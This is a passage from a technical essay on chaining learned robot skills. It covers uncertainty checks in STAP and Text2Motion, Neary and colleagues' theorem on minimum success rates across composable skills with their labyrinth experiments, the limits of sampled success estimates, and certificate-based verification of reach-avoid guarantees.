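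The search makes such errors more harmful. Suppose 990 of 1,000 candidate plans have a 60% chance of success, and the Q-functions predict this correctly. The other ten lead to unfamiliar states, and their predicted chance of success is 95% when the real one is 10%. Only 1% of the predictions are wrong, but the planner picks one of these ten plans because their predicted chance is the highest.

STAP addresses this by estimating the uncertainty of each Q-value with a method called SCOD, which is applied after training and uses the skill's training data. The planner discards a fixed number of the most uncertain plans and takes the best of the rest. Text2Motion, a later system in Agia's thesis, instead trains several networks to predict each skill's success and rejects a skill if their predictions differ by more than a set threshold. The predictions tend to differ more in states unlike the training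 data.

The team tested SCOD on two tasks in which the planner also had to choose the skills. In the hook task, STAP succeeded 97% of the time without SCOD and slightly less often with it. In the other task, the robot had to put a given number of objects on a rack. Some of the available objects were stacked, tipped over or behind the robot, positions that did not occur in the skills' training. SCOD raised success considerably by steering the planner away from plans that relied on these objects.

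The unfamiliar states in the test were present from the start, so the test does not show how well the check detects those that earlier skills create. The check also covers only the predicted state. If a block slips, the real handoff state may be unfamiliar even though the predicted one was not. Text2Motion reduces this risk by replanning the remaining parameters after each skill.

The uncertainty check can also reject plans that would succeed. If the skill that turns on the stove had never trained with a drawer open, the check might reject a plan that uses it then, even though the drawer is out of the way. Discarding a fixed number of plans removes some even when all are familiar and keeps some even when none are. An uncertainty threshold avoids this but may leave the robot without a plan.

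Planning cannot make up for missing training. Agia and colleagues stress that skills must be trained at least partly on states likely to arise in the tasks. If every state in which one skill can end lies outside the next skill's initiation set, no choice of parameters will connect the two skills.

A robot can sometimes avoid such a pair by choosing another order, as Zhang and colleagues did in the kitchen using measured skill envelopes. In Text2Motion, a language model proposes orders and STAP estimates which are feasible. Text2Motion succeeded in 82% of runs on a set of tabletop tasks, compared with 13% for earlier methods that chose one skill at a time. All the methods had the same uncertainty check, so the gain came from planning ahead.

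STAP requires the positions of the relevant objects and must predict how they will move, which is difficult in an unfamiliar home. Its Q-functions also estimate whether a skill will do what it was trained to do, which may not be what the task requires. *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) reports that STAP struggled when a cube had to end within 5 cm of a target position. Its placing skill had learned to put an object down stably, not to put it in a specified place.

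In *Generative Skill Chaining*, Mishra, Xue and colleagues (2024) try to avoid unfamiliar handoffs while generating the plan. They train a diffusion model for each skill on examples of its start state, parameters and resulting end state. To plan skills in a new order, they sample from all the models together, favouring handoff states that are common among both the first skill's end states and the second skill's start states. They still use a learned success predictor to choose among the finished plans, but they train it on failed attempts as well as successful ones.

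## Guarantees that hold from every permitted start state

If each skill succeeds often enough from *every* state in which it may start, it doesn't matter which of those states the previous skill ends in. Designers then don't need to test every order of skills, which takes too long, or rely on a planner to predict handoff states, which it can get wrong. *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis et al., 2021) developed this idea into a theorem and a training method. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal et al., 2023) extended both to policies that work from camera images.

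### Entry conditions, exit conditions and a minimum

They define a skill much like an option, with a policy and a set of entry conditions *I* under which it may start. A skill also has a set of exit conditions *F*, under which its task is complete, and a time limit of *T* steps, which together replace an option's termination probability.

From every state in *I*, the skill's policy must reach *F* within *T* steps with probability at least *p*.

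A skill's entry conditions are its declared initiation set, and the skill meets the requirement only if the declaration is true. Jiang and colleagues call a declared region "faithful" if the policy works throughout it. They also want the region to be informative, meaning not much smaller than the region where the policy works. A skill with a single entry state is easy to verify but of little use in a chain.

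Neary and colleagues call a set of skills composable if, for any two of them, the exit conditions of one either lie entirely inside the entry conditions of the other or do not overlap with them at all. If they overlapped only partly, the second skill might or might not be able to start after the first succeeded. Agia requires only that one skill's end states overlap with the next skill's start states for a plan to be feasible. A chain that meets this weaker condition may succeed sometimes but could still fail in most runs.

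### The theorem and its proof

The method represents the task as a map. Each point is a set of states from which the same skills can start, and each skill is a link from one point to another. In this map, each skill succeeds with probability exactly *p*, and any failure ends the task, so the predicted success rate of a fixed chain is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ. The theorem guarantees that the real success rate is at least this high if the skills are composable and each meets its requirement.

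The proof follows the chain one skill at a time. Suppose all the skills so far have succeeded. The robot is then in one of the next skill's entry states, and α(*s*) is the probability that it is in state *s*. The next skill's chained success rate is

Σ α(*s*) *p*(*s*) ≥ Σ α(*s*) *p* = *p*,

because *p*(*s*) is at least *p* for every entry state and the probabilities α(*s*) add up to 1. Each skill therefore multiplies the chain's success rate by at least its own minimum. Nobody has to know α, which is the distribution of handoff states, because it drops out of the result.

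If each of three chained skills succeeds at least 95% of the time from every entry state, the whole chain is guaranteed to succeed at least 85.7% of the time (0.95³).

A high average success rate doesn't guarantee that a skill will work from every permitted start state. Suppose a skill has 100 equally likely entry states, always succeeds from 99 of them and never succeeds from the other. Its average success rate in isolation is 99%, but its minimum success rate is zero. If the previous skill always ends in the state that fails, the chain always fails. The total variation bound doesn't rule this out, because it allows a failure rate of 100% here.

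The engineer could remove the bad state from the entry conditions, which would raise the minimum to 100%. Composability would then require every earlier skill to avoid ending in that state. This moves the difficulty to the earlier skills, much as skill chaining does, but it reveals the difficulty before anyone runs the chain.

The guarantee can also be far below the chain's actual success rate. In the earlier example of easy and hard kitchens, every skill has a minimum success rate of 80%, so the guarantee for twenty skills is about 1%, but the chain succeeds 51% of the time.

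### Revising the requirements in a labyrinth

Neary and colleagues tested the method in a simulated labyrinth, where an agent had to reach a goal without touching lava, with a probability of at least 95%. Twelve skills each covered one part of the labyrinth. In the simplest version, the agent moved on a grid by turning or stepping forward, and each action had a 10% chance of producing a different action's effect. There were 1,600 possible states, each a combination of the agent's position and direction.

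The system chose the requirements itself, in a loop:

1. It looked for the lowest set of minimum probabilities that would still give 95% success along some route.
2. It trained one skill, for example the one furthest below its requirement, for 50,000 steps.
3. It estimated that skill's success rate from 300 runs and updated the map.
4. Once a skill had used 500,000 training steps, the system stopped requiring more of it than its estimated success rate.

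The system first chose the shortest route, which used four skills and passed through the lava rooms. Two of the skills needed a success rate of about 97%, and the other two needed nearly 100%. But the skill for crossing the upper lava room only reached 88%, because random slips sent the agent into the lava. The system then switched to a longer route that avoided lava and used five other skills, each of which needed to succeed 99% of the time. This was just enough, since 0.99⁵ is about 95.1%. After further training, the estimated success rate for the whole task rose above 95%.

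The system again changed its route when the agent saw only images of its immediate surroundings. The upper lava skill reached 94%, which gave a predicted success rate of 91% for the whole task, four points too low. In a third version, the agent rolled a ball by pushing it with a continuous force, and the system again abandoned the route through the lava rooms.

Training the skills was also faster than training a single policy for the whole task. On the grid, the skills needed under two million steps and the single policy needed about thirty million. In the ball version, the single policy never met the requirement. Neary and colleagues note that the comparison is unfair, because their method receives the entry and exit conditions in advance.

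Another experiment tested new combinations of skills in four ball labyrinths built from the same six rooms. The system trained three skills for the first labyrinth, then reused two of them in the second and trained only one more. The measured success rate in the second labyrinth matched the prediction. By the fourth, the system could assemble a route entirely from existing skills and predict that the route would meet the 95% requirement, without taking any steps in that labyrinth. This is the approach's main attraction for a household robot.

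### What 300 runs can establish

The theorem requires the lowest success rate over all entry states. The 300 runs started from entry states drawn uniformly at random, so they estimated the average instead. The skill that fails from one of its 100 entry states would start there about three times in 300 runs and score roughly 99%. There is a 5% chance that no run would start there, and the skill would then score 100%.

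On the grid, the predicted success rate for the whole task stayed close to the measured one throughout training. Neary and colleagues present this as support for the theorem, but a true minimum would normally give a prediction below the measured rate. The close match suggests that success varied little between entry states, or that the handoff states resembled the random ones. In either case, the average would predict success well in this labyrinth without guaranteeing it.

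The average success rate is also uncertain after 300 runs. A skill that succeeds in 297 of them could have a true average as low as 97.4% at 95% confidence. Five skills at that rate would complete the route only about 88% of the time.

Neary and colleagues suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured rate is likely to be from the true one. To bound the minimum, an engineer would have to apply it to each entry state separately. Testing *m* states with *n* runs each shows, with confidence 1 − δ, that no true success rate is more than ε below its measured value if

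*n* ≥ ln(*m*/δ) / (2ε²).

For 100 entry states, a margin of two percentage points and 95% confidence, this requires about 9,500 runs from each state, or 950,000 in total. At a minute per run, a real robot would need almost two years. In a small simulation of a fully observed grid with 1,600 states and known slip probabilities, one could instead calculate the success rate from each state exactly.

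The ball version has infinitely many entry states, because the ball may start anywhere within 0.5 metres of a given point, moving in any direction at up to 0.5 metres per second. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling gives "only rough estimates" of the minimum success rate over these states. No finite number of runs can establish that minimum without an assumption about how quickly the success rate changes between neighbouring states. If the rate changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and every entry state is within distance *r* of a tested one, the true minimum is at most *Lr* below the lowest rate among the tested states.

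Even then, covering the ball's entry region to within 5 cm in position and 5 cm per second in velocity takes at least 10,000 test states, each run many times. For a robot arm, *L* may be very large, because moving an object by a millimetre can decide whether the arm catches on it.

Some later work on verification still samples start states. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) reports 1,000 successful simulated runs from random start states and concludes with 99.9% confidence that a new run will succeed. That conclusion holds only if the new run's start state comes from the same distribution as the tested ones, and a handoff state may not. *ScenicProver* (2025) lets engineers write a contract for each learned component, stating what the component assumes and what it must achieve under those assumptions. But it measures how often a system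 satisfies a contract over a distribution of runs, so a high probability does not rule out failure from some start states.

### What the guarantee still assumes

Even correct minimum success rates apply only if the next skill starts in one of its entry states. In the image-based labyrinth, Neary and colleagues assumed that every skill would stop when it reached its exit conditions. Household robots have to detect this themselves, and Orchestra's best progress network switched too early 2.6% of the time. If such errors were no more common than this from any entry state, and each one made the run fail, a 95% minimum would fall to 92.4%, and the guarantee for three such skills would fall from 85.7% to 78.9%.

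Quartey trains skills to predict their own effects along with their actions. This could help a robot monitor its progress. But because the same network makes both predictions, an unfamiliar scene might cause the network to choose the wrong action and also predict that the action will work.

The state description must also include everything that affects the policy, including the potato in the bowl. Neary and colleagues faced a simple case of this problem when they reused skills in new labyrinths, because the same room would have produced different inputs in different labyrinths. So they changed each policy's input from the ball's position in the whole labyrinth to its position relative to the skill's starting point.

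In the proof, each policy uses only what it has observed since it took over. A policy that carries over old images or unfinished actions from the previous skill could behave differently than it did in testing, even from the same entry state, so its tested minimum would no longer apply.

Composability is harder to achieve in a kitchen than in a labyrinth, because more carries over from one skill to the next. Suppose pushing a plate requires the drawer to be closed. A skill that puts a bowl on the stove can finish with the drawer either open or closed, so its exit conditions overlap only partly with the plate skill's entry conditions. The engineer would have to treat the bowl skill as two skills, one for each position of the drawer. If later skills depended on ten doors and drawers, the bowl skill could have 1,024 versions. They could all share one policy, but each would need its own minimum.

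Retraining a skill invalidates its minimum, because the tests measured the old policy. The other skills' minimums remain valid as long as the retrained skill keeps the same exit conditions. If skills are instead tested on the states their predecessors leave, changing one skill means retesting all the later ones.

### Proving a minimum for a whole region

Mathematical certificates can replace sampling. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) train each skill together with a second network *V* that assigns a non-negative number to every state. *V* must be at most 1 in every entry state and at least λ in every unsafe state, with λ > 1. Until the agent reaches the target or *V* exceeds λ, the expected value of *V* must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step.

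If a non-negative quantity starts at 1 or less and does not rise on average, its chance of ever reaching λ is at most 1/λ. The skill therefore reaches its target safely with probability at least 1 − 1/λ from every entry state, or at least 75% for λ = 4. The paper also proves a slightly tighter bound.

A program checks these conditions in a continuous space by dividing the space into small cells. It uses limits on how quickly the networks and the system can change to show that the conditions hold throughout each cell. If it finds a violation, it returns the states involved to training as counterexamples.

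In the experiment, random noise disturbed an agent moving through nine rooms. The method could not certify a single policy for the whole journey, but it certified nine separate skills, with minimum success probabilities from 57.7% to 75.1%. The skills could be chained because each one's target region was the next one's entry region. The best route used three skills with minimums of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which guaranteed at least a 33.0% chance of completing the journey.

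This is much lower than the 95% in the labyrinth experiments, but it is a proved minimum rather than an estimated average. The true success rate is probably much higher, since the plotted runs never hit a wall. The proof requires an exact model of how the agent moves and how the noise is distributed, which engineers rarely have for a robot that handles household objects.

Certifying a policy after training often fails. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that engineers may have to retrain a deep policy repeatedly with little indication of what to improve, so it trains the policy and certificate together. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses forward analysis to check that all runs from a given set of start states reach the goal safely, and backward analysis to look for the start states from which all runs do so. The backward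 analysis is a rigorous counterpart to the classifiers in skill chaining.

A certificate can also become invalid when the surroundings change. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) calculates how much of the guarantee survives a change in a known region, even if the robot's behavior there is unknown. Let *c* be the lowest value of the certificate in that region. If *c* is at least 1, the new guarantee is the smaller of the old one and 1 − 1/*c*. In the paper's example, a robot moves between two rooms with a guaranteed success rate of 88%, and then an obstacle appears in a third room. The guarantee falls to 70%, which means *c* is about 3.3. The calculation takes roughly a thousandth of the computation needed for a new certificate.

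The certificate and the measured skill envelopes from the kitchen experiments both depend on how likely the robot is to enter the affected space. Unlike the envelopes, the certificate gives a proved limit, but it requires a model of the robot's motion.

Large policies still cannot be verified directly. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, note that available tools can verify networks with a few hundred neurons, while modern motion planners often have millions. They instead sample a fixed plan from the large network and have a controller with at most 100 neurons follow it. They then calculate a region that must contain every state the robot could reach from any start in a small box, under any disturbance up to a stated size. If that region stays within the safe states and ends inside the goal, the plan is certified for every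 start in the box.

The same calculation could show that skills can be chained by showing that every state in the final region meets the next skill's entry conditions. So far, the team has used it for ground robots and quadcopters, whose motion is much easier to model than a gripper's contact with a drawer or a cup.
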